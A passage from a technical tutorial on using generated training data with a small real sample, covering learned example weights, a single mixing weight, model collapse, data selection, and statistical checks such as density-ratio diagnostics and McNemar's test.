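The firm could also choose weights by their results. It would train on the weighted generated questions, measure the loss on the real sample, and adjust the weights to lower that loss. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, write this as a problem with two levels:

- **Inner level:** for given weights w, find the parameters θ*(w) that minimise Σ wᵢ · (loss on generated example i).
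- **Outer level:** choose the weights, none of them negative, that minimise the average loss of θ*(w) on the real sample.

An exact solution takes a lot of computation because every change to the weights requires retraining the model. Ren and colleagues therefore look only one training step ahead.

### Weighting by agreement between gradients

The gradient of a loss is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let gᵢ be the gradient on generated example i, g_real the average gradient on real examples, and α the step size.

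1. Give each generated example in a batch a trial weight εᵢ. One training step then moves the parameters from θ to θ − α Σ εᵢgᵢ.
2. For a small step, the real loss changes by about −α Σ εᵢ(gᵢ · g_real), where the dot marks the usual product of two vectors.
3. Raising εᵢ therefore lowers the real loss if gᵢ · g_real is positive and raises it if the product is negative.
4. Set **wᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · g_real)** and divide by the sum over the batch. Then take the actual training step with these weights.

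Suppose the model has two parameters and the real gradient is (2, 1). Generated question A has gradient (3, 1) and question B has (−1, 1). Their dot products with the real gradient are 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 for A and −1×2 + 1×1 = −1 for B, so A gets all the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the real loss falls by about 0.07, compared with 0.03 if each question had a weight of 1/2. If B's gradient were (−1, 4), its dot product would be 2, and the weights would be 7/9 and 2/9.

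This method needs no density ratio, so it still works when a domain classifier can separate real from generated text perfectly. A feature that identifies generated text, such as an apostrophe, affects the weight only if it affects the gradient. The method also responds to wrong labels. In two-class logistic regression, swapping an example's label reverses the direction of its gradient. A late-parcel question labelled "refund" therefore has a gradient that opposes those of similar real questions labelled "delivery", and it tends to get a weight of zero.

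Ren and colleagues calculate the weights by differentiating through the trial step, which makes training take about three times as long. The outer loss requires labels, so the firm cannot use an archive of unlabelled messages to compute it. The firm also needs to keep the real questions in its final test separate from those that guided the weights.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs after changing 40% of the labels to a single wrong class. With 100 correctly labelled images to guide the weights, the method reached 86.7% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 59.5%, or 85.2% with early stopping and fine-tuning on the same 100 images. With 15 correctly labelled images, the method came within about two percentage points of its best result, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning matched the method at about 1,000 images.

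These results are encouraging for a firm with 200 real questions, but some of the benefit may come from making the weights uneven, whether or not they are learned. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over all classes, random weights reached 86.1% without using any correctly labelled images, while learned weights reached 86.9% using 1,000. Random weights did much worse (69.5%) when all the errors pointed to one class, which is closer to the consistent mistakes of a language model.

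### Ten thousand weights and 300 real questions

If the firm learns a separate weight for each of 10,000 generated questions, it can overfit its real sample as badly as if it had trained on that sample directly. We can see why in logistic regression. With each label yᵢ written as +1 or −1, the gradient of the loss on generated question i is −sᵢ(θ)yᵢxᵢ, where sᵢ(θ) is one minus the probability that classifier θ gives to that question's label.

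1. Training with equal weights gives a classifier θ₀ at which the gradients cancel, so Σ sᵢ(θ₀)yᵢxᵢ = 0. This assumes that no linear classifier separates the generated classes perfectly.
2. Pick any other linear classifier θ, and set wᵢ = sᵢ(θ₀)/sᵢ(θ).
3. The weighted gradients at θ add up to −Σ wᵢsᵢ(θ)yᵢxᵢ = −Σ sᵢ(θ₀)yᵢxᵢ = 0.
4. The weighted loss has a single minimum, so training with these weights produces θ.

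By choosing the weights, the firm could therefore produce any linear classifier, including one that has memorised the real sample. With 400 embedding features and 300 real questions, such a classifier almost always exists. The real loss could then fall almost to zero even though the classifier had learned nothing from the generated questions. In practice, the firm would start from equal weights and stop long before that point.

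The argument also implies that the danger depends on both the number of weights and the flexibility of the final model. A classifier with ten parameters can't memorise 300 questions, however freely the weights vary. In the earlier theoretical case from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, four real examples are enough to guide the selection because only two of the model's coefficients affect its predictions in the limit.

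Restricting the choice of weights also helps. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the extra loss from choosing weights on a finite sample. Up to a constant, the bound is √(2 ln(K/δ)/n), where K is the number of possible weightings, n is the number of examples that guide the choice and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If the firm may keep or drop each of its 10,000 questions, K is 2^10,000. With 300 real questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is then 6.8, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. If the firm instead chooses among 20 weighting rules, the bound is 0.2.

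A small weighting network is one such restriction. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) trains one to turn an example's current loss into its weight. As *CMW-Net* (2022) describes it, the method fits the network's parameters to a small set of correctly labelled examples with balanced classes, using the same two-level problem. But Ren and colleagues point out that a high loss can mean a wrong label, which calls for a lower weight, or a rare kind of example, which calls for a higher one. If the firm's long generated questions are both rare and often mislabelled, no function of the loss alone can give them all the right weight.

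A held-out split is the simplest safeguard. The firm could fit the weights on 150 real questions and stop when the loss on another 50 no longer falls, although a loss averaged over 50 questions is noisy.

### SunGen: learned weights without real labels

Gao and colleagues designed SunGen, an early use of learned weights on generated text, for the case where no real labels exist. They used GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, to generate 200,000 labelled texts for each of eight classification tasks. Each text has its own weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. The method trains a small classifier with the current weights, measures its loss on a separate set of generated texts, adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and repeats these steps 50 times.

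The second set of generated texts also has wrong labels, so the outer level uses a loss that is robust to them. This loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the stated label. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of q, its expected loss is proportional to 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1. The usual logarithmic loss is lowest at q = 0.8, so minimising it fits the classifier to the errors.

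The table compares this method with a version that used real examples and the logarithmic loss at the outer level. Accuracies are in per cent, for a small network that was not pretrained.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights guided by real examples | Weights guided by generated examples (SunGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 71.5 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Amazon | 80.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Yelp | 85.0 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
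| Rotten Tomatoes | 73.5 | 80.1 | 83.2 |

Real labels therefore brought no clear advantage on these four tasks, all of which involve classifying reviews as positive or negative. Across all eight tasks, SunGen raised the average accuracy of the small network from 74.4% to 81.6% and of DistilBERT, a pretrained model, from 83.2% to 86.0%.

On IMDb, wrongly labelled reviews tended to get low weights. A strong classifier trained for the task agreed with the labels of only 4.6% of the 10,000 lowest-weighted reviews, compared with 86% of the 10,000 highest-weighted ones. On Amazon and Yelp, the selected reviews had slightly more wrong labels than the unselected ones, yet classifiers trained on them performed better. Gao and colleagues suggest that the method also drops easy, repetitive reviews.

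SunGen can't correct everything the firm needs corrected. If the language model labels most questions about late parcels "refund", the tolerant loss is lowest for a classifier that does the same. The generated validation texts also contain no information about which questions customers ask. Kuo and colleagues, whose IMP-Loss did better than SunGen in the comparison above, object that the number of weights SunGen has to learn grows with the training set.

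### BOOST: weighting whole conversations

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) applies two-level weighting to trajectories, which are records of whole conversations. Its method, BOOST, trains language models to play Twenty Questions, sell cars and shop on a simulated website. Before fine-tuning, the model writes one synthetic version of each recorded training trajectory, copying the first two steps and then writing both sides of the rest.

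In BOOST, a small network computes each trajectory's weight from its embedding. To avoid second derivatives, BOOST trains two versions of the model, one on the weighted training data alone and the other on that data plus a validation set of recorded trajectories. A trajectory's weight increases if its loss is lower under the version that was also trained on the validation set.

The table shows the rewards with few training trajectories and one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested. Higher is better.

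| Task and model | Recorded data, equal weights | Recorded and synthetic, equal weights | Recorded data, learned weights | Recorded and synthetic, learned weights (BOOST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Shopping, Llama-3-8B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Car sales, GPT-2 | 26.7 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 40.9 |
| Twenty Questions, GPT-2 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.90 | 3.46 |

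Most of the improvement over equal weights appeared without synthetic data. Adding synthetic data to the weighted method helped in all eight low-data comparisons (four with each algorithm), but each gain was smaller than twice its standard error. With roughly three to forty times as much training data, adding synthetic data helped in only three of six comparisons.

The comparison with equal weights also favours BOOST because its main model trains directly on the validation trajectories, which come from the same categories as the test tasks, such as the same car brands. The baselines with equal weights were apparently not trained on those categories. ScaleBiO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same validation data, but it learns only one weight for all recorded trajectories and one for all synthetic ones. BOOST did better in five of six low-data settings, for example 0.40 against 0.35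 on shopping with Llama, so separate weights seem to help.

The split fractions imply validation sets of roughly 240 trajectories for shopping, 530 for car sales and 4,800 for Twenty Questions. The last two are larger than the corresponding low-data training sets. Only the shopping set is close in size to the firm's 200 questions, and GPT-4 rather than people produced its "real" trajectories. Each trajectory is also a whole conversation, which carries more information than one labelled question.

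Verma and colleagues prove a bound that balances the weighted training result against the effective sample size and the remaining difference between tasks. The bound holds only for weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover overfitting from choosing the weights.

### Mixing human and Gemini preferences

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* tests learned weights on reward models, which give higher scores to responses people prefer. Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. One set had 45,000 pairs with human labels. Another had 110,000 different pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, whose choices matched human ones only 68% of the time. The target was a set of 3,000 human preferences on expert-level prompts, with 547 more for testing.

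With equal weights, the 45,000 human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and adding the Gemini labels raised it. With learned weights, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all, below that of the weighted human data alone. Both sets had the same kind of prompts and responses, so the experiment shows that weights can make biased labels useful, but not that they can correct unrealistic questions.

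The study calculates how each weight affects the target loss after a whole segment of training, typically 5% to 10% of the run, which is further ahead than Ren and colleagues look. It finds that looking only a step or so ahead works significantly worse. The method takes substantial compute even for a model with half a billion parameters. In two tests, it needed 49 and 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no other method could match with less compute.

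Even 3,000 target examples did not prevent overfitting. When the method learned a weight for each of 155,577 human-labelled pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones only improved the fit to the target set. The study used a separate set of 100 examples to decide when to stop. It also tested a linear function of text embeddings in place of the individual weights. This function performed about as well and could weight new examples, but its 4,609 parameters are still far too many for 200 real questions. The firm would need a rule based on perhaps five or ten features.

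One experiment tested how to divide scarce real data between guiding the weights and training the model. The real data were up to 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and coding. Using 250 of them to guide the weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss than using all of them for either purpose, whatever the number of real preferences tested. A few hundred real examples can therefore guide weights usefully, but the smallest number tested was about 1,700, so at least 1,400 more went into training. The firm has only 200 questions for both purposes. It should first compare learned weights with simply adding those 200 to the training set, which takes much less computation.

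## Is one weight for all the generated data enough?

If the firm adds its real questions to the training set, it has to decide how much they should count next to 10,000 generated ones. The simplest rule uses a single number α, between 0 and 1, for the generated data's share of the total weight. The real data gets the rest, and each share is split equally among the questions in its group. The firm needs no density ratio and has only α to fit to its real sample.

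### The best weight for an average

Suppose the firm wants to estimate the mean of a quantity with variance 1. It has n real and m generated examples, and the generator's mean is off by b. The firm's estimate is (1 − α) times the real average plus α times the generated average.

1. The real average has an expected squared error of 1/n.
2. The generated average has an expected squared error of b² + 1/m, because its bias remains however many examples there are.
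3. The two averages are independent, so the combined estimate has an error of (1 − α)²/n + α²(b² + 1/m).
4. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives **α = (1/n) / (1/n + b² + 1/m)**.

With 300 real examples, 10,000 generated ones and a bias of 0.05, using only the real data gives an error of 0.0033, and using only the generated data gives 0.0026. The best α is 0.0033/(0.0033 + 0.0026) = 0.56, which reduces the error to 0.0015. Each real example then counts 26 times as much as a generated one. Pooling the data with equal weights means α = 0.97 and gives an error of 0.0025, which is hardly better than ignoring the real data.

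The generated set is worth about 385 real examples (1/0.0026), so the best mixture is as accurate as 685 real examples. Generating more would barely help, because even unlimited generated data with this bias are worth only 1/b² = 400 real examples.

The firm doesn't know b, and a wrong guess can increase the error. If the bias were 0.2, an α of 0.56 would give an error of 0.013, four times that of the real data alone. The firm can't measure a bias of 0.05 in a single average, because the difference between its real and generated averages has a standard error of 0.059.

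The real sample can give a much better estimate of α when one α serves many quantities. For d averages, the best α is d/n divided by the expected squared distance between the real and generated averages. With 100 independent averages, each off by 0.05, using the observed distance typically gives an α within about 0.07 of the best one.

### From averages to trained models

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, apply the same idea to training. "Surrogate data" is their term for any cheaper substitute for real data, including generated data. They minimise

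(1 − α) · (average loss on real data) + α · (average loss on surrogate data) + a regularisation penalty.

With a very large surrogate set, the second term acts as another penalty, pulling the model towards the one that fits the surrogate data best. Jain and colleagues show that, for averages, the best α always beats using real data alone, however different the surrogate data are. They link this to Stein's paradox, which concerns estimating three or more means together. Moving the estimates towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount reduces their total expected error, and that amount can be calculated from the same data.

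Unrelated surrogate data can lower the error, but tuning the ridge penalty can lower it more. In one of their simulations, a linear regression had 500 features, 1,000 real examples and almost no penalty, and adding surrogate data that followed a completely unrelated rule lowered the error. In that setting, standard formulas for ridge regression give an error of about 1.0 for real data alone and 0.56 for the best mixture with unlimited unrelated data. A ridge penalty of the right strength gives 0.41 with no surrogate data. Surrogate data from a similar rule, with its coefficients at an angle of 30 degrees to the real ones, would reduce the error to 0.18. The firm should therefore tune its penalty on the real data first, and count only the further improvement as a benefit of the generated data.

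Jain and colleagues find that, for models with few parameters, the usefulness of surrogate data depends on how far they move the model's parameters from the values that work best on real data. Generated questions with an obvious artefact can therefore be useful, even if a domain classifier distinguishes them perfectly from real ones, as long as the same model works well on both.

### Predicting the best weight

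To avoid training a model for every α, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data:

**excess error ≈ α²S_∞ + [α²(S_m − S_∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²R_n^(1/β)]^β**.

Excess error is the amount by which the error on real data exceeds the lowest achievable error. R_n is the excess error after training on n real examples alone, S_m after training on m surrogate examples alone, and S_∞ after training on unlimited surrogate data. The exponent β describes how quickly the excess error falls as real data increase. With β = 1, the formula reduces to the one for averages.

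Suppose R_n is 10 percentage points, S_m is 9, S_∞ is 8 and β is 0.5. The best α is then about 0.6, and the predicted excess error is 6.9 points, well below that of either source alone. The firm would estimate these inputs by training models on different-sized subsets of the real data and, separately, of the generated data, then fitting a curve to each set of results. Curves fitted to subsets of only 300 questions would be noisy, so trying several values of α directly may be just as reliable.

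Jain and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data and on several real data sets, averaging ten runs for each combination of n, m and α. The table shows the limits that they estimated from models trained on one source at a time:

| Real data | Surrogate data | Model | Error with unlimited real data | Extra error with unlimited surrogate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Logistic regression | 10.1% | 14.8 points |
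| IMDb film reviews | Goodreads book reviews | Logistic regression | 10.1% | 10.1 points |
| IMDb film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Small neural network | 14.5% | 9.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | Residual network | 0.1% | 19.9 points |

Book reviews were a better surrogate for IMDb reviews than other film reviews were, so similarity of subject is a poor guide to choosing surrogate data. In the tests with Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the neural network, the best weighted mixture always had a lower error than either source alone, and its error fell as either source grew. Without weights, adding more surrogate data sometimes raised the error. The scaling law predicted the effect of the weight α well for most combinations.

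These experiments are only indirect evidence for the firm. None of the surrogate inputs in the table came from a generative model. The CIFAR-100 labels came from a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the surrogate data already contained information from many real examples. The IMDb tests had 10,000 real reviews for validation, far more than the firm's 300 questions.

### When the best weight is close to zero

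Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Model collapse is a severe loss of performance caused by training on generated data. They study linear regression in which the real and generated inputs have the same distribution but the generated labels follow a different rule. If the two sets are pooled, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

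where n is now the total number of examples, d the number of features, σ² the noise variance and p the generated share. The constant c² is the average squared difference between the two label rules. More data reduce the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling unless p approaches zero. This holds even if only 1% of the data are generated, although the second term is then just 0.0001c².

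Dohmatob and colleagues also examine the weighted objective of Jain and colleagues. They conclude that the best α approaches zero, and that any fixed positive α leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Their experiment with 10,000 real examples and 100 features agrees. (Their printed formula for the best α tends to 1 instead, which contradicts the text around it and is probably a misprint.)

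The formula for averages gives both results, depending on the amount of real data. Here the generator's bias is again 0.05, there are 10,000 generated examples, and the squared errors are multiplied by 1,000:

| Real examples | Best α | Error, real data alone | Error, best mixture | Error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.56 | 3.33 | 1.46 | 2.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.56 |
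| 30,000 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.18 |

Dohmatob and colleagues assume that real data keep growing relative to the number of features while the generator's error stays the same, so eventually the real data are accurate enough on their own. Jain and colleagues ask how to make the best use of a fixed real sample, which is the firm's problem. The collapse result is a good reason for the firm to lower α as it labels more questions, but not to discard the generated data when it has only 300 labelled questions.

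The order of training also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study the same kind of label error with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model one example at a time. If the examples arrive in random order, the error again has a floor proportional to p². Training on all the generated data first and the real data afterwards removes the floor, because the later updates gradually erase the generator's influence. The proof assumes that the amount of real data keeps growing, so 300 real examples might correct only part of the error. Training in this order is still an easy alternative to test, and it doesn't require choosing α.

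### Repeated training and the golden ratio

Some systems train each new model partly on the output of the previous one. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analyse this case when n new real examples arrive in every round and the previous model generates another m. Let w be the weight on the real data, so w = 1 − α. For a mean with variance 1, the long-run squared error V can be found as follows:

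1. The new estimate is w times the real average plus 1 − w times the generated average, which is the previous estimate plus sampling noise.
2. In the long run the error is the same in every round, so V = w²/n + (1 − w)²(V + 1/m).
3. Solving for V and minimising over w gives **w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2**, where k = n/m. The error is then w/n.

With equal numbers of real and generated examples, k is 1 and the best w is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run error is 0.618/n, compared with 1/n for one round of real data and 0.667/n for pooling with equal weights. With 300 real and 10,000 generated examples in every round, the best w is 0.16, which gives a long-run error of 0.16/n, compared with 0.51/n for pooling.

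He and colleagues derive the same formula for large samples in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, extend the 0.618 result to linear regression with no penalty and more features than examples. With a ridge penalty, they find the best real-data weight is at least one half in the cases they analyse.

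The firm shouldn't simply set w to 0.618. That value comes from models in which the generator is an earlier version of the model being trained and its errors come from sampling noise. But another company's language model has its own bias, which new questions from the firm's customers do not reduce.

### Keeping some examples and dropping others

The firm could also keep some generated examples and drop the rest, which gives each one a weight of 1 or 0. Even keeping a random subset partly substitutes for α. Ba and colleagues derive the best amount of generated data for pooled linear regression. For the mean in the first example, with equally noisy real and generated data, the best number is n/(2nb² − 1) if 2nb² is greater than 1. Otherwise, adding more generated examples always helps.

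With 300 real examples and a bias of 0.05, the best number of generated examples to keep at random is 600, which gives an error of 0.0022. This error is lower than from pooling all 10,000 (0.0025) but higher than from keeping them all with an α of 0.56 (0.0015). Random selection therefore discards useful information, and selection is better than weighting the full set only if it finds the more useful examples.

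Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, ask which examples those are. They study linear regression in which real and generated data follow the same label rule but their features have different means and covariances. Covariance describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. They prove that a difference in covariance affects the error on real data but a difference in means does not, as long as the real sample is large enough relative to the number of features and the generated set. The model already learns from the real examples how to predict around their mean, so the generated examples don't need to have the same mean. A difference in means does matter when the model is trained only on generated data.

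If the total amount of variation (measured relative to the real data) is fixed, the best generated covariance is proportional to the real one. Rezaei and colleagues prove this when there are more examples than features, and in a special case when there are fewer. They use the result to select generated images for each class. Starting with an empty set, they repeatedly add the image that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real images, with both covariances computed on 32 features from a pretrained network.

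They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 200 real images per class and 800 selected from a pool of 10,000 generated ones. The generators were GANs with deliberately limited variety. The table shows accuracy on real images in per cent:

| Training images | Network trained from scratch | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| Real and random generated | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Real and generated, chosen by DS3 | 52.8 | 68.2 |
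| Real and generated, chosen by covariance | 54.0 | 69.2 |
| Upper bound from real images | 61.1 | 74.4 |

DS3 keeps the clusters of generated images that are nearest to real ones. Covariance matching clearly beat random selection in both columns, but its lead over DS3 was larger than chance would explain in only one of them, the one for the pretrained network. With images from text-to-image models, covariance matching did about as well as the best alternative. When training from scratch, for example, it scored 54.5% and DS3 scored 54.2%.

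A test with sets of 30 real and 60 generated microscope images is closer to the firm's scale. Accuracy was 86.8% with real images alone, 87.3% with random selection, 89.7% with DS3 and 90.0% with covariance matching. The standard deviation between runs was about two points. A covariance matrix of 32 features contains 528 different numbers, so estimating a separate matrix for each subject from a few dozen real questions would be very imprecise. The firm would need fewer features or a single matrix for all subjects.

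### Selection when labels may be wrong

Covariance matching does not account for wrong labels. Ba and colleagues prove that an example's value depends both on its label error and on what its input adds to the data already chosen. In a test on CIFAR-10, the best amount of generated data fell as the labels became less reliable. A rule based only on inputs still selected the whole pool, while a calculation that used labelled real examples came close to the best amount.

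The selection method, Training-Aware Target Coverage, gives each candidate example two scores. The training effect estimates how much one update on the example would reduce the loss on a labelled real sample. The coverage score measures how much the example's input adds in directions that are common in the real sample but rare in the training data. The method ranks all candidates once by training effect, then picks the one with the best coverage from the top two. For the second pick it looks at the top four, and so on, leaving out examples it has already chosen and recalculating coverage each time.

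The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model first trained on 2,048 real examples. Another 512 real examples guided the selection from a pool of 4,096 generated solutions, 65% of which were verified as correct. With 128 solutions selected by this method, the model answered 87.3% of 1,024 test problems correctly. It reached 86.1% with OptimSyn, which estimates each example's influence on the target loss, and 85.2% with selection by coverage alone. Covariance matching was among the methods that did worse than OptimSyn.

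The lead over OptimSyn is about 13 problems, and it disappeared when both methods selected 512 solutions. The advantage over coverage alone grew to 3.0 points. This supports checking labels as well as inputs, but the 512 guiding examples alone outnumber the firm's real sample. The method also can't detect wrong labels on kinds of question that the real sample lacks.

### One number or 10,000

A single weight is safer than 10,000 separate ones when the firm cannot say how its generated questions differ from real ones, or when a domain classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly. It also leaves much less room for overfitting the real sample, as Gao and colleagues' bound showed for a choice among 20 weighting rules. The firm can also include α = 0 among the candidates and use the real data alone if the generated data do harm.

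However, one weight is not enough even in the simple example with short and long questions, because α cannot change their proportions within the generated data. The unweighted error rate is six percentage points too low, so the best α for estimating the true rate is only 0.11. The estimate's typical error is then 1.95 percentage points, barely below the 2.06 points from using the 300 real questions alone. Separate weights for short and long questions reduce it to about 0.8 points, even though the firm has to estimate those weights from the same 300 questions.

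The firm can combine the two approaches by using density-ratio weights for a few question types that are common in both samples, then choosing α for the weighted generated data as a whole. The type weights correct the difference the firm can measure. If generated long questions are also easier than real ones, a lower α reduces the effect of that difference. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) offers a way to choose both the number of generated examples and their common weight from earlier tasks, provided that the new task resembles them. Without similar earlier tasks, the firm could try five values of α from 0 to 1 and compare them by cross-validation on the real questions outside its test set.

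## How can a small real sample show whether the correction helped?

Weights can bring generated data closer to real data without improving the model, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found on the Banknote data. The firm therefore has to check the trained model as well as the weights. It makes sense to check the weights first and discard bad ones, because this mostly requires real inputs without labels.

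### Checks that need no labels

An effective sample size below 200 is a warning sign, because the firm's 200 real questions may then estimate an average more precisely than the weighted set does. Staff can also check how much of the total weight falls on the 1% of examples with the largest weights. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) reports that importance weights often follow an exponential or geometric distribution, with many small weights and a few large ones. With exponential weights, the top 1% of examples hold 5.6% of the total. In the earlier case of a rare kind of question with a weight of 100, they hold about 11%. If the share is much higher, staff should read the 100 questions in the top 1% and check their labels.

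The firm should also compare the weighted feature averages with averages from real questions it did not use to fit the weights. Suppose it fits the weights on 160 real questions and compares the averages with those of another 40. Even if the weights match the 160 perfectly, each feature's difference has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, so this check finds only large mismatches. With 20 features, about one will differ by more than two standard errors by chance.

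A new domain classifier can detect differences in combinations of features. The firm trains it to tell real questions from weighted generated ones, then scores it on held-out examples of both. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that such a classifier performs at chance level, a ROC-AUC of 0.5, when there is no shift. With 40 real questions in the test, the standard error is about 0.05, so a score of 0.55 is consistent with perfect weights. The new classifier should be a different kind from the one that produced the weights, or it may overlook the same differences.

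| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | Far below the number of generated examples | Weights that are even but wrong |
| Weight on the top 1% | Much more than about 6% | Errors spread over many moderate weights |
| Feature averages | Differences of several standard errors | Differences in spread or in combinations of features |
| Fresh domain classifier | ROC-AUC clearly above 0.5 | Differences outside its features, and kinds of question too rare to appear in the real sample |

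These checks can't detect wrong labels because they use only the inputs. The simplest remedy is to have staff label 100 generated questions, drawn in proportion to their weights, without seeing the generated labels. If staff disagree with 10 of those labels, the true share of wrong labels is probably between 5% and 18%.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a test of whether two data sets share a label rule. One version uses density-ratio weights to make the inputs match and trains a domain classifier to tell the data sets apart using both inputs and labels. If the weights are right and the classifier still beats chance, the label rules must differ. The test needs labelled real questions, and very large or irregular weights can destabilise it.

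### Judging generated data by its density ratio

Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Density Ratio Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Synthetic Data*, use the estimated ratio itself to measure quality. They fit ŵ(x) with uLSIF and summarise it as the Pearson divergence:

**divergence = average of ŵ over real data − ½ · average of ŵ² over generated data − ½**.

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. In the two-type example, it is 1.5625 − 0.78125 − 0.5 = 0.28125. With correct weights, the effective sample size is N/(1 + 2 × divergence), which is again 6,400.

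A permutation test shows whether the divergence is larger than chance would produce. It repeatedly shuffles which examples count as real, recalculates the divergence, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original. Gonzalez Poses and Volker applied this test to their insurance data. A random split had a divergence of 0.02 (p = 0.38), while the split between southern and northern regions had one of 0.11 (p < 0.001).

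The individual ratios show where the generator goes wrong. Volker and colleagues generated records to imitate 5,000 people from a US population survey. Their first generator did not account for the many people who receive no social security payments and pay no property tax. A plot of the ratios showed too many generated records with payments just above zero and far too few around $12,000. Modelling the zeros separately reduced the average divergence from 0.41 to 0.10. The firm could use such a plot to improve its prompts.

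Small samples make the measure unreliable. In simulations, Volker and colleagues built three generators of increasing quality and counted how often each measure ranked them correctly. Random guessing would give the correct ranking 17% of the time.

| Data | Real examples | Pearson divergence | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 continuous variables | 100 | 65% | 86% | 22% |
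| 50 continuous variables | 100 | 54% | 83% | 34% |
| 50 continuous variables | 1,000 | 98% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 categorical and 5 continuous | 100 | 14% | 51% | 14% |
| 3 categorical and 5 continuous | 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 13% |

The nearest-neighbour estimate compares how close each real example is to others in the two sets. The logistic regression score measures how far a domain classifier's predictions are from the overall share of generated data. This score did badly even with 1,000 examples because, without interaction terms, it compares little more than averages, and all three generators matched those.

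More flexible models generally ranked the generators better, even when their individual ratios were noisy, because the divergence averages out the noise. They may not be better for weighting, where noisy ratios do more harm. Volker and colleagues also warn that uLSIF shrinks the ratio towards zero where data are sparse, so a poor fit in the tails can go unnoticed.

### Comparing models on held-out labels

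Only real labelled questions can show whether the model improved, because tests on generated data can mislead. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) compared two groups of images that were similar in real photographs but noticeably different in generated ones. A test on the generated images alone had a very high rate of false positives.

A small real test set gives valid but imprecise results. At 80% accuracy, 200 test questions give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. If two models had separate test sets of this size, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of 4 points.

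Testing both models on the same questions is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose exactly one model is right on 20 of the 200 questions, and the weighted model wins 14 of these to 6. Its accuracy is 4 points higher, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss:

1. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 5.8%.
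2. A result at least as lopsided in either direction has twice that chance, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.12.

A score of 15 to 5 would give a p-value of 0.04. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the true gain is 4 points and the models continue to differ on a tenth of questions, the firm would need about 490 test questions for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With 100, the chance is less than one in four.

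The firm should also use its test set only once. If it tries ten equally good models on 100 test questions, and for any two models there are ten questions where one is right and the other wrong, the best score will be about 3.4 percentage points too high on average.

### Repeated cross-validation

The firm can compare methods by cross-validation on the 200 questions outside the test set. Within each split, it must estimate the weights, choose the penalty and train the model without the held-out questions. The generated questions stay in the training data for every split, except any that are rewrites of a held-out question.

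Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, recommend many more splits than usual. With K random splits, the variance of the average result is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K,

where σ² is the variance of one split's result and τ is the covariance between two splits, which share many questions. More splits reduce only the first term. An older approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of data held out. If that share is a fifth, 20 splits should be about as precise as one split with 4 times as much test data. In the real-data experiments of Eve and colleagues, the factor was as high as 11.

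The result describes the average performance of a training procedure, not the particular model that the firm will use. That is suitable for choosing between weighting methods, but judging significance is harder. *Time for a change* (2016) explains that an ordinary t-test on cross-validation results produces far too many false positives, because the training sets overlap. A common correction replaces 1/K in the variance of the average difference with

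1/K + (test size)/(training size).

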